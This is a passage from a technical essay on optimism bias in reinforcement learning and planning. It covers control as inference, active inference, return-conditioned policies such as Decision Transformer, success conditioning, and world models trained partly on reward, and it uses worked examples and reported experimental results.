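This is the expected return plus a bonus for randomness in the policy (its entropy). Working backwards through this objective gives the ordinary backup, which uses $E[V]$ instead of $\log E[e^V]$. In the example, the gamble now has weight $e^{0.4} = 1.49$ and the safe action has weight $e^{1} = 2.72$, so the agent gambles with probability 0.35. The probability of winning the gamble stays at 0.1 whatever the prize.

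The repaired planner is the less accurate of the two at inference. Its final distribution has a divergence of 0.77 from the exact answer, because it departs from that answer on the one point where following it would be harmful. A planner needs a description of the runs its actions will produce, whereas the exact answer describes successful runs.

The remaining 0.35 comes from the bonus for randomness and has nothing to do with beliefs. A designer can reduce it by lowering the temperature, a number that divides all the rewards before the planner takes their exponentials. A low temperature makes the repaired planner behave more and more like one that just maximises expected reward. Under exact inference, it makes matters worse:

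| Temperature | Exact inference: gambles | Exact inference: probability of winning | Fixed dynamics: gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | nearly 1 | 0.002 |

If an agent also learns its world model from this kind of inference, its optimism can become permanent. *VariBASed* (2026), a paper on agents that must learn an unfamiliar environment while planning in it, warns that fitting the parameters of the unrepaired model makes an agent learn overoptimistic transitions, rewards and beliefs. The next round of planning would then add more optimism to a model that is already too optimistic. The paper's method again lets the assumption of success change only the policy.

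### An entropy correction and what it corrects

Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku (2024) showed in *What type of inference is planning?* that the usual kinds of inference differ only in how much weight they give to various entropy terms, and that planning corresponds to its own set of weights. They found that the kinds of inference earlier researchers had used for planning are adequate only in environments with little randomness.

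Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) tested a correction based on this work in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*. They call the tendency to assume favourable outcomes whatever the agent does "optimistic inference". *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) describes the correction as a penalty on plans that rely on lucky outcomes. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that it stops the planner from counting a reduction in uncertainty in a plan's favour when the reduction came from noise the planner can't control.

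In one test, a simulated agent that could see only the nine squares around itself had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the room behind it. It succeeded in 4 percent of 100 episodes without the correction and in 89 percent with it. In the second test, the Reactivity Maze, the correction lowered the average reward. An agent in this maze can retreat to a safe state worth 0.33 or head for one of several goal states, which pays 1 if it is the right one and −1 if it is wrong. A detour to a cue would reveal which goal is right. Over 200 episodes, neither planner visited the cue. The uncorrected planner always took the safe option and earned 0.33, while the corrected one earned 0.18 on average.

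The formula for the correction helps explain both results. It adds the entropy of the actions, given the state, to the free energy that the planner minimises. Free energy already contains this entropy with a minus sign, so the two cancel and the planner loses its bonus for acting at random. In the door task, the planner looks 20 steps ahead, so a bonus for randomness at every step can outweigh the goal. Nuijten and colleagues themselves attribute the failures to an inability to coordinate the sequence of steps.

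But the correction alone doesn't hold the probabilities of the next state at their true values, and in these two experiments the optimiser was free to change them. The corrected planner would then take the gamble from the earlier example every time, since 1.85 is more than 1. The Reactivity Maze looks like a case of this. Guessing between a right and a wrong goal at even odds is worth 0 on average, well below 0.33, but the logarithm of its average exponential is 0.43. The corrected planner reached the right goal in 17 percent of episodes and the safe state in 64 percent, and its average reward is consistent with a wrong guess in nearly all the rest. If this reading is right, the jump from 4 to 89 percent mostly measures the harm done by rewarding randomness, and we can't tell from these experiments how much harm the optimism does. If the dynamics were also held fixed, the correction would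 give plain maximisation of expected reward.

### When the agent doesn't know the odds

Holding the dynamics at their true values assumes that the agent knows them. A learning agent has only estimates, some of them poor, and control as inference normally uses the best estimate and ignores how uncertain it is. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) uses a very small problem to show how badly this can turn out.

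An agent has $N$ actions. The first pays 1 coin. The second pays either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, and one try reveals which. The others all pay slightly less than 1. An agent that will face this choice many times should try the second action immediately, because a bad result loses it 3 coins once, relative to taking the first action, while a good result gains it 1 coin on every later round. A planner that considers only average rewards values the second action at 0 and the others at about 1. At a temperature of 1, it tries the second action about 4 percent of the time with ten actions and about 0.4 percent with a hundred. Lowering the temperature reduces this further.

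O'Donoghue and colleagues compared methods by their regret, which is how much less total reward an agent earns than one that knew the truth from the start. The best possible average regret here is 1.5. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2, however many actions there are. Soft Q-learning, the standard algorithm from control as inference, has a regret that grows in proportion to $N$ even at the best temperature, and would typically grow exponentially at other temperatures.

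The same pattern appeared in a harder test called DeepSea, where an agent crosses a grid whose only real reward is in the far corner. To reach it, the agent has to move right at every step, and each of those moves carries a small penalty. Thompson sampling solved large grids, but soft Q-learning did not. The results were much the same when neural networks replaced the tables of values.

Their preferred remedy, K-learning, also uses the logarithm of an average exponential, but here the formula is useful. The average is over the agent's uncertainty about how good an action is. In the small problem, at a temperature of 1, the uncertain action scores 1.33 and the known one scores 1, so the agent soon tries the uncertain action. Until it tries the action, its probability that the action gives a reward of +2 stays at 0.5. The bonus shrinks as the agent gains experience with an action, because there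 is less left to learn. Optimism about a die has no such benefit, since throwing it more often doesn't improve the odds. So whether the risk-seeking formula is a mistake depends on what the agent is uncertain about, and on whether the optimism affects only how it scores actions and not its probabilities.

Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) proved a more general limit in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*. An agent that samples its actions at a fixed temperature always has at least some constant probability of choosing each action, including bad ones. So if there is always a clearly best action at the start of an episode, the agent loses reward at a steady rate forever. The result covers control as inference with dynamics taken from the data, so an agent can avoid the reward-as-evidence error and still learn poorly.

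### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience, developed mainly by Karl Friston, that treats perception, learning and action as parts of a single process of inference. An animal has to keep its body temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. According to the theory, the animal has a model in which the sensations of a healthy body are probable, and it acts to bring those sensations about. The designer of an active inference agent specifies a probability distribution over observations or states instead of a reward function, and gives high probability to the ones the agent should seek. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*, call this an "optimism bias" in the agent's model.

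Active inference sounds like the reward-as-evidence error adopted as a principle. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) makes this criticism in technical form by writing both frameworks in the same notation and comparing where value enters. In control as inference, the designer adds value through a success variable attached to an otherwise unbiased model of the world. Active inference has no such variable and puts value into the prior over observations, which the paper describes as "contaminating the veridical generative model with value-imbuing biases". A generative model predicts what the agent will observe, and "veridical" means true to the world. Putting value into the prior leaves the agent with one fewer distribution in which to keep an unbiased account of its observations.

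They didn't regard this as simply a defect. Putting value in the prior also adds a term to the objective that rewards the agent for gathering information, whereas an agent using control as inference explores only by acting at random. They also noted that biased perception fits the view of a school of cognitive science that doubts whether perception and action are separate stages.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), including Friston, take the opposite view. They argue in *Active Inference* that the framework explicitly preserves the classical division between beliefs and desires. On their account, beliefs are the probabilities the agent assigns to hidden states and to its model's parameters after seeing the data, and desires are its prior preferences over observations. An agent can believe it is in one state while preferring an outcome that hasn't happened, and this tension drives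 its choice of action.

The equations in Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, support this for the standard version with discrete states. The agent infers its state by minimising a free energy made up of how likely its observations are and how likely each transition is. The preferences don't appear in it. They appear in a second quantity, the expected free energy, which scores each possible plan $u$:

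$$G(u) = D\big(q(x \mid u)\,\|\,\hat p(x)\big) + \text{ambiguity} - \text{novelty}$$

The first term, called risk, is the divergence between the states $x$ that the agent predicts under the plan and the states it prefers, $\hat p$. Ambiguity measures how poorly observations would reveal the state, and novelty measures how much the agent would learn about its own model. Plans with lower scores are better.

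In the gamble, there is nothing to learn and nothing hidden, so only risk counts. With preferences proportional to the exponential of reward, the agent gambles with a probability of 0.43, compared with 0.35 for the repaired planner, because the divergence also favours plans with varied outcomes. But it still assigns a probability of 0.1 to winning if it gambles, and this wouldn't change if the prize did. A distribution that is never used to predict anything and never updated on disappointing evidence works as a utility function, whatever it is called. For an agent like this, the payoff-change test has to compare predictions for the same plan, because the agent's overall forecast of where it will end up should depend on its preferences, which affect what it will do.

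Preferences can still make such an agent's model less accurate by affecting what it observes. Torresan and colleagues gave four agents different preferences in a small grid world. Agents with intermediate goals along the route performed best but learned less about how the environment works, since they spent less time exploring it. This gap in their knowledge results from efficient travel, not from treating reward as evidence about the world.

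The separation is weaker in some newer versions, where the aim is to derive everything from one quantity. Nuijten and colleagues put the model, the preferences and some extra terms that encourage information-seeking into a single free energy. They show that it equals the average of $G$ plus a complexity term, which penalises the planner for moving its predictions away from the model but doesn't prevent it from doing so. If the optimiser may adjust the predictions along with the plan, as it could in their experiments, the total for the gamble is lowest when the predicted probability of winning is 0.71, and the planner gambles 80 percent of the time. Their own tasks wouldn't have shown this, because in both mazes an agent that visits the cue first can reach the goal without relying on luck. Their full method did this in every episode and got the maximum reward.

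Approximations can create the same gap. A mean-field approximation gives separate unknowns separate distributions and fits each distribution to the others. If an agent is unsure of its transition probabilities and plans by conditioning on success, this approximation fits those probabilities partly to the agent's imagined successes, which shifts them towards high-value successor states. A structured approximation can prevent this by holding the transition probabilities to what the data support. For example, Kandemir and Çelikok analyse a version of control as inference in which the planner uses only the average of the transition probabilities under the agent's posterior. The mean-field form doesn't cause the error by itself, since the agents of Torresan and colleagues also use it but keep their preferences out of the free energy to which they fit their beliefs.

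## Learning to act from episodes that went well

Planning by assuming success requires a world model, but a designer can build in the same optimism without one. The designer first trains a policy, in the form of a neural network, on past episodes to predict each action from the state and the return that the episode went on to earn. The designer then gives the network a high target return, and the agent takes the action that the network predicts.

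Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the idea in 2019 and called it upside-down reinforcement learning, because the return becomes an input instead of something to predict. Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021, made the idea popular. It uses a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, and bases each prediction on the history of the episode as well as the current state. The appeal is mostly practical, since training a network to reproduce recorded actions tends to be stable, while methods that learn a value function are often hard to debug.

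Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the network learns if it has unlimited data. Write $\beta$ for the policy that produced the record and $g$ for the target return. By Bayes' rule, the trained policy is

$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

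An action becomes more probable if it preceded a return of exactly $g$ more often than other actions did, regardless of what else it led to.

### A lottery ticket and a wage

Suppose each past episode consisted of one choice, made by tossing a fair coin. One option was a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The other was a day's work for a wage of 5. A record of 1,000 episodes would contain about 50 winning tickets, 450 losing tickets and 500 wages.

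The highest return in the record is 10, so the designer sets 10 as the target. All 50 episodes with that return began with a ticket, so the trained policy always buys one. It earns 1 on average, whereas choosing by coin toss earned 3 and working every day would have earned 5. The policy would still buy a ticket even if only one in a million won, as long as the record included at least one winner. Collecting more data wouldn't change this.

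The mistake is to treat luck in the data as an effect of the action. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) split the return of an episode into the policy's average return, the effect of the agent's actions (skill) and the effect of later chance events (luck). For a winning ticket, the average is 3. Buying the ticket lowers the expected return from 3 to 1, so the skill is −2, and the draw then raises it from 1 to 10, so the luck is +9. Return-conditioning attributes the whole return of 10 to buying the ticket. For a day's work, the skill is +2 and the luck is zero.

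The policy has no explicit probabilities to check with the payoff-change test, but it acts as if tickets always win. If the designer also trained the network to predict the result of the draw, its predicted chance of winning would be 1 when the target was 10 and 0 when the target was 0, even though the ticket's real odds are the same in both cases.

### Tests in gambling and driving

A target of 5 would have produced the right choice in this example. But a well-chosen target isn't always enough, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed with a small gambling environment. The agent has three actions, and the record contains each of them equally often. One always pays 1, which is the best average available. The other two are gambles that lose on average, but one of them pays 1 half of the time, with an average return of −2.5. With a target of 1, two thirds of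 the matching episodes took the safe action and one third took this gamble. The policy copies those proportions and averages

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$$

*Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated driving test in which the agent's car follows another car on a straight road. Half of the time the leading car brakes hard at the last possible moment, and otherwise it speeds up. The agent can't tell in advance which will happen. It earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash.

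When its target was set to the highest recorded return, Decision Transformer crashed every time the leading car braked. Its average return was 28.5, compared with 58.0 for a network that imitated all the recorded driving. When the researchers lowered the target to the average return of the best recorded driver, it stopped crashing but drove too cautiously on clear roads. Its average return rose to 68.9, and tuning the target by hand raised it to 73.4. Villaflor and colleagues found the best target quite arbitrary and doubted that anyone could guess it in a more complicated setting without testing the policy.

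These problems went unnoticed for a while because most standard tests, such as simulated walking robots and Atari games, involve little or no randomness.

### Separating luck from choice

Paster and colleagues' remedy, ESPER, replaces each episode's own return with the average return of similar episodes. One network sorts the episodes into clusters. It is trained to form clusters that help predict the agent's actions but don't help a second network predict what the environment will do next. A cluster of only winning tickets would reveal the result of the draw, so winning and losing tickets have to share a cluster. ESPER then labels every ticket 1 and every day's work 5, so an agent given the highest available target, 5, chooses work.

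Paster and colleagues also tested ESPER on two games. In their version of Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it fails to block the rightmost column 20 percent of the time. An agent can win reliably through good play, or it can stack four pieces on the right, which wins quickly but only if the opponent fails to block. Half of the record came from an agent that only stacked pieces on the right. In a shortened version of the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random and the agent earns 1 for building a 128 tile. The comparison included Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns a value function and is designed to keep its estimates low. The best possible average is 1 in all three tasks.

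| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 (or at most 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two conflicting figures for Decision Transformer at Connect Four. The lower one is more plausible, because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24. In the game 2048, training on all five million steps instead of 5 percent of them did not improve plain return-conditioning, while ESPER came closer to its targets.

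Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, object that ESPER deals with chance in what state comes next but not with chance in the reward itself. It can also blend two very different behaviours into one policy if they happen to have the same average return. Their own method gives the policy a learned summary $z$ of the episode's future in place of a return. With $h_t$ for everything up to and including the state at step $t$, the summary must satisfy

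$$I(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Once the history and the action are known, $z$ must reveal nothing more about the reward or the next state. It can record that the agent bought a ticket, but not that the ticket won. A value function then estimates the average return for each $z$, and the agent samples many summaries and follows the best. Yang and colleagues proved that the policy earns, on average, what this value function predicts, provided that the record reflects the real environment and training is exact.

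The Dichotomy of Control paper tested its method on a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. In one version, the good arm succeeds 90 percent of the time but makes up only 10 percent of the recorded pulls, while the bad arm succeeds 10 percent of the time and makes up the rest. Each arm therefore accounts for half of the recorded successes. Plain conditioning on success pulls the arms equally often and succeeds half of the time, whereas Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible rate of 90 percent.

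Villaflor and colleagues separate luck from choice by training two models, one of the agent's behaviour and one of the environment. Their system, SPLT, has a small set of codes for driving styles and another for what the other cars might do. It simulates every pairing of the two, at most 256, and picks the style with the best worst-case outcome. In the braking test it never crashed and scored 78.5, about the same as the best driver in the recorded data.

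SPLT would choose the wage over the lottery ticket because the ticket's worst case is 0. But it ignores how probable each future is, so it would also choose the wage over a ticket that paid 10 with probability 0.99, if its model included the losing draw. Yang and colleagues add that the codes can still contain information about luck. In a harder driving simulation, SPLT completed 96.3 percent of routes in heavy traffic, and Decision Transformer with the maximum target completed 92.0 percent. A method that learned a value function reached 99.0 percent, so this older approach may be the simplest fix where it trains stably.

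### When plain return-conditioning works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that a return-conditioned policy comes close to its target under three conditions:

- Coverage: from any starting state, the record reaches the target return with a probability of at least $\alpha$.
- Near-determinism: at each step, the chance that an action has anything other than its usual result is at most $\epsilon$.
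- Consistency: the target falls by the amount of each reward as the agent collects it.

For an episode of $H$ steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the target by at most

$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

If nothing after the start is random ($\epsilon = 0$) and the designer sets the target to the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. But even a little randomness can make the guarantee uninformative. With ten steps, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an unexpected outcome at each step and a target that 1 percent of episodes reached, the bound allows a shortfall of 10.2, which is more than the largest possible return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed examples showing that the bound can't be much improved.

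Even without randomness, return-conditioning needs a record that contains complete episodes that went well. Methods based on a value function can join the good first half of one episode to the good second half of another, but return-conditioning generally can't. In long tasks, good episodes can be so rare that the record would have to grow exponentially with the number of steps to include them.

### Copying success

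Developers nevertheless routinely use a close relative of this method. They let a language model attempt many problems, then train it to imitate the attempts that succeeded. Russo (2026) proved in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that if success is a yes/no outcome and is exactly what the designer cares about, a policy that perfectly imitates the successful episodes succeeds at least as often as the policy that produced them.

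Let $Q(s,a)$ be the chance of eventual success after action $a$, and $V(s)$ the chance of success from state $s$, both under the old policy $\pi_0$. The new policy is

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Suppose the new policy picks one action and the old policy picks the rest. The chance of success is then the average of $Q^2$ under the old policy, divided by $V$. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, which is $V^2$, so this chance is at least $V$. Using the new policy for the remaining steps too can't lower it.

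Lucky successes stay in the data but do no harm, because $Q$ averages over good and bad luck. Each action therefore gains or loses weight according to its true success rate. In the lottery example with a target of 10, by contrast, the weight depends on the chance of a jackpot, which isn't what the designer wants to maximise.

The method's weakness is that it may hardly change the policy. Russo's example has one arm that succeeds with probability 0.495, another that succeeds with probability 0.505, and data in which each was pulled equally often. The new policy pulls them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would give 0.505, so the update closes 1 percent of the gap. Each further round of collecting data and imitating the successes multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 1.02, so it would take about 230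 rounds to pull that arm 99 percent of the time.

Russo proved that the relative gain from one new action equals the variance of $Q$ divided by $V^2$, a ratio he calls action-influence. The gain also equals the chi-squared distance between the old and new policies, so a developer can estimate it by measuring how far the policy has moved, without running the new policy.

Repetition can also correct undue pessimism. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a card game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, and opening with a heart wins half of the time whatever follows. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the games they open with a diamond, because they usually pick a heart later. A policy that imitates the winners opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even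 though it would always follow with two more diamonds. It wins 2/3 of its games, up from 3/8 for the random players, and two more rounds of imitation raise this to 3/4 and then 5/6. Douglas and colleagues proved that exact repetition converges to an optimal policy if the original policy tries every action in every state. With limited data, a useful action can disappear from the recorded games before the policy becomes optimal.

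### Luck the new policy can't repeat

The guarantee covers the actions in successful episodes, but the events in those episodes may be atypical because they depend partly on luck, which imitation can't reproduce. Russo warns against confusing the states visited in those episodes with the states the new policy will visit.

Suppose a delivery van skids on half of its trips along an icy shortcut, and arrives on time after 10 percent of the trips with a skid and 90 percent of those without. Only 10 percent of the on-time trips will include a skid. A policy trained on the on-time trips will still skid half the time when it takes the shortcut, but it will have seen few examples of how to steer out of a skid. A perfect imitator could handle the skids, but a real network learns from a limited number of examples and may do badly. Russo's bound on the loss in performance grows with the mismatch between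 the states in the training trips and the states the policy encounters. The mismatch vanishes if each action has only one possible result, as in text generation, where each new word is added to the text.

A world model trained on the same on-time trips would estimate the chance of a skid at 10 percent. This is the reward-as-evidence error, in which the estimate is too low because skids reduce the return and the late trips that would have corrected it are missing from the data.

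### When a threshold defines success

Many tasks have a numerical return instead of a yes/no outcome, so designers often count an episode as a success if its return exceeds a threshold. Russo compares this with a method that preserves the original goal. The designer scales returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each episode as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A policy's success rate then equals its average scaled return, and the guarantee applies.

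In the lottery example, dividing by 10 gives a day's work a success rate of 0.5 and a ticket one of 0.1. The choice of threshold matters a great deal:

| What counts as success | Chance of choosing work | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (past behaviour) | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| Random label, in proportion to the return | 0.83 | 4.33 |
| Return above 4 | 0.91 | 4.64 |
| Return above 5 | 0 | 1.00 |

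The threshold of 4 does better than the faithful labels because it separates the two actions more sharply. A threshold above 5 selects for luck and makes the policy worse than the coin. Russo found the same pattern with 100 arms, of which 99 had volatile returns averaging 0.5 and one reliably returned about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds helped a lot, but very high ones favoured the volatile arms and lowered the average return.

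Russo attributes the failures earlier researchers found to this kind of mismatch between the success criterion and the real goal. The explanation fits the braking test, where the policy did worse than plain imitation of the recorded driving. It also fits the gambling environment, where the criterion ignores how much a failed gamble loses, although the policy still did better there than the data it learned from. It doesn't fit 2048, which already has a yes/no outcome, or the bandit whose arms succeed 90 and 10 percent of the time. In the bandit, conditioning on success gives a success rate of 50 percent, compared with 18 percent for the recorded behaviour and 90 percent for the best policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues, who devised the example, count this as a failure because they compare the policy with the best one. By Russo's standard it is a large improvement. The shortfall in 2048 probably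 also comes from too small a step beyond the recorded behaviour, along with imperfect training.

### Taking one's own actions as evidence

Russo's theorem assumes that the recorded agent chose its actions using only information that the new policy will also have. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this assumption fails. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a series from those before it, learns from a record of the expert's choices and their results, but the record doesn't show where the prize is until after the expert has chosen.

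The model correctly predicts that the prize will be in whichever box the expert opens. If the model chooses for itself, it picks each box half of the time and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the true chance is 1/2. Keeping only the successful episodes wouldn't help, because the expert never failed.

The model has treated its own action as evidence about the hidden state, which Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion. It learned from an expert who knew which box held the prize, so it takes its own random choice of box as a sign that the prize is there. This is related to the reward-as-evidence error but has a different source, because the model would be equally certain of finding whatever the expert had been looking for, even if finding it earned no reward.

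The repair is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. In the theory of causation, an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, sets a variable from outside and cuts its link to whatever normally determines it. Write $\theta$ for the location of the prize and $o$ for what the box turns out to contain. After an ordinary observation of the expert, the belief about $\theta$ is

$$P(\theta \mid a, o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

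After the model's own action, the middle factor has to go:

$$P(\theta \mid \mathrm{do}(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta, a)$$

Before the box is open, the belief about $\theta$ is then just the prior, and the predicted chance of a prize is 1/2. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. This correction requires knowing which variables influence which, and a record of actions and results alone doesn't contain that information.

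Ortega and colleagues point out that choosing a target is also an action. In the casino, a model conditioned on a payout would raise its probability that the machine is loose from 0.5 to 0.7, even though nobody has pulled the lever and the designer has only requested a payout.

Retraining a model on the results of its own actions also reduces self-delusion, and doesn't require an expert. Douglas and colleagues trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings were the same in every game, while the other five varied and only the experts knew them. The lock always opened for the experts, so the model learned to expect it to open after setting the last switches itself. The researchers then let the model play, labelled the games it lost as failures and trained it on these games. The divergence between its predictions and the true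 chance of the lock opening fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate stayed at about 17 percent because it still had to guess the last five settings.

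## World models trained partly on reward

A world model trained only on punctual delivery trips underestimates how often skids happen, because reward determined which trips were in its data. Some designers go further and deliberately put reward into the model's training objective.

Reward usually shapes an agent's policy but not its world model's transition probabilities, which only have to fit the data. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement as a repeating cycle. The agent acts in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. A neural network then learns to predict the stored observations by compressing each one into a short summary and predicting the next summary from the current one and the action. Finally, the policy practises on imagined episodes inside the network before the agent returns to the real environment.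 DreamerV3, a widely used system, works this way.

But a more accurate model doesn't always earn an agent more reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. The mismatch is that designers train the model for accuracy but use it to earn reward. They trained 1,000 models of a simple task, balancing a pole on a moving cart. A model's accuracy across the full range of possible states wasn't clearly related to the reward an agent earned by planning with it. They then took one good model and searched for changes to its last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters, that would lower the reward without making the model fit the data worse. The reward dropped from 176 to 98, while the fit slightly improved.

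A network of limited size can't model everything accurately, so it seems sensible to use reward to decide where it should be less accurate. But training on reward may also bias the errors toward making the agent's situation look better than it is.

### One objective for the model and the policy

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy together, so that both try to produce episodes that are realistic and have a high return. If the environment involves chance, the model that does this best differs from the true one. Write $p(\tau)$ for the true probability of an episode $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ for its return, which has to be positive. The best model is

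$$q(\tau) = \frac{p(\tau)\,R(\tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} p(\tau')\,R(\tau')}$$

Suppose an action has a good outcome with probability 0.1 and a return of 9, and otherwise a bad outcome with a return of 1. Weighting each probability by its return gives 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the model assigns each outcome a probability of 0.5. This is the exponential tilt with the logarithm of the return as the payoff. Multiplying every return by ten therefore leaves the model unchanged, but adding ten to every return lowers the model's probability of the good outcome to 0.16.

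Used naively, this model would be a disaster. The action is really worth 1.8 on average, but under the model it appears to be worth 5, so the agent would prefer it to a safe return of 2. Eysenbach and colleagues prevent this by changing the reward that the policy learns from. For a single choice like this one, the altered reward is

$$\log R + \log\frac{p}{q}$$

The second term charges the agent for any outcome that the model has made too probable, and compensates it for any outcome the model has made too rare:

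| Outcome | True probability | Modelled probability | Log return | Log of true over modelled | Altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (return 9) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.20 | −1.61 | 0.59 |
| Bad (return 1) | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The average altered reward is 0.59, which is the logarithm of 1.8, the true average return. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the average altered reward never exceeds the logarithm of the true average return, for any model and policy, so a policy that does well by this measure must do at least as well in reality. An accurate model also gives a valid bound, but here it would be looser, at 0.22, which corresponds to a return of only 1.25. In longer tasks the method applies the correction at every step, and the simple version of the bound may stay below the true value even at its tightest.

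Statisticians use the same trick, called importance sampling, to study rare events. They simulate the rare event more often than it really happens and give each occurrence less weight. With an accurate model of the action above, an agent would need about 580 simulated tries to estimate the average return with a standard error of 0.1. With the rosy model, and each return multiplied by $p/q$, every try gives exactly 1.8. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that uses the same rosy model for this reason. The correcting weights were crucial to the method's performance in tests on simulated driving.

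However, the correction depends on $p$, which the agent doesn't know. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell real transitions from simulated ones. The guarantee holds only if the classifier is optimal.

The method worked as intended in small grid worlds. In one, random noise pushed the agent in all directions equally. In the trained model, the noise pushed towards the goal, and the agent solved the task faster than one that learned from the true dynamics. In another, the model was too coarse to represent some obstacles. The agent avoided them because the classifier detected that the model was unreliable there, whereas a version without the classifier term tried to go through a wall. An earlier method, VMBPO, leaves out the logarithm of the reward, so its model has the same exponential tilt as that of a planner that assumes success. In a test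 with three states, VMBPO chose a state with slightly higher reward, from which wind blew the agent away half of the time, and received less reward overall than it would have in the calmer state.

For simulated robots, however, Eysenbach and colleagues dropped the altered reward and kept the optimistic model. The altered reward penalises an agent for going where its model is inaccurate, which is often where it needs to explore, and including it made performance worse. One model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot's arm before the arm had touched it. The agent still matched a leading method that uses an ordinary model on three locomotion tasks and beat it on four manipulation tasks. But the training method may also have made the model more realistic in other ways, so these results don't show that the optimism helped. Nothing in this version cancels the effect of reward on the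 model's probabilities, and if the policy relies on them, the agent is wrongly treating its reward as evidence about the world.

### Pessimism that an agent never tests

A better argument for deliberate optimism is that an agent without it can get stuck on a false belief. Suppose that the agent in the casino can choose in every round whether to pull the lever or sit out, and always acts on the hypothesis that best fits its data. The machine is loose, but the first pull leaves the tray empty, which has a probability of 0.3. "Tight" now fits the data better, so the agent sits out. Sitting out reveals nothing about the machine, so the agent never stops believing that it is tight.

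The opposite mistake corrects itself, because an agent that wrongly takes a tight machine to be loose keeps pulling and soon learns from the empty trays that it was wrong. The errors that last therefore tend to be too pessimistic. As Mete and colleagues explain, the control theorists Borkar and Varaiya showed in 1979 that such an agent ends up with correct predictions for the actions it settles on, but perhaps not for any others, and its policy can stay worse than the best one forever.

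Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, observed both halves of this pattern in DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3. In one maze, a shortcut crossed deadly lava. After the agent had learned to go around the lava, Balloch made it safe. DreamerV2 never found the shortcut, although two other agents did. When he instead made harmless lava dangerous, DreamerV2 adapted fully. The experiment didn't isolate the cause, but these results are what one would expect from an agent that never tests its pessimistic predictions.

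### A bonus for rosy models

P. R. Kumar and A. Becker proposed a remedy in 1982, called reward-biased maximum likelihood. After $t$ steps, the agent picks the model $p$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,\max_\pi J(p,\pi) + \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\text{steps}} \log p(s' \mid s,a)$$

Here $J(p,\pi)$ is the average reward that policy $\pi$ would earn if $p$ were true. The sum is the log likelihood of everything the agent has seen, so without the first term the agent would choose the model that best fits its data. The first term gives a bonus to models in which the agent could do well, and $\alpha(t)$ sets the size of that bonus.

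The bonus must shrink to zero ($\alpha(t) \to 0$), so that the model ultimately depends on the data. But $t\,\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, so that the bonus can eventually outweigh any fixed amount of discouraging evidence. Kumar and Becker proved that under these conditions the model converges to the truth and the policy to an optimal one, except in a share of steps that shrinks to zero.

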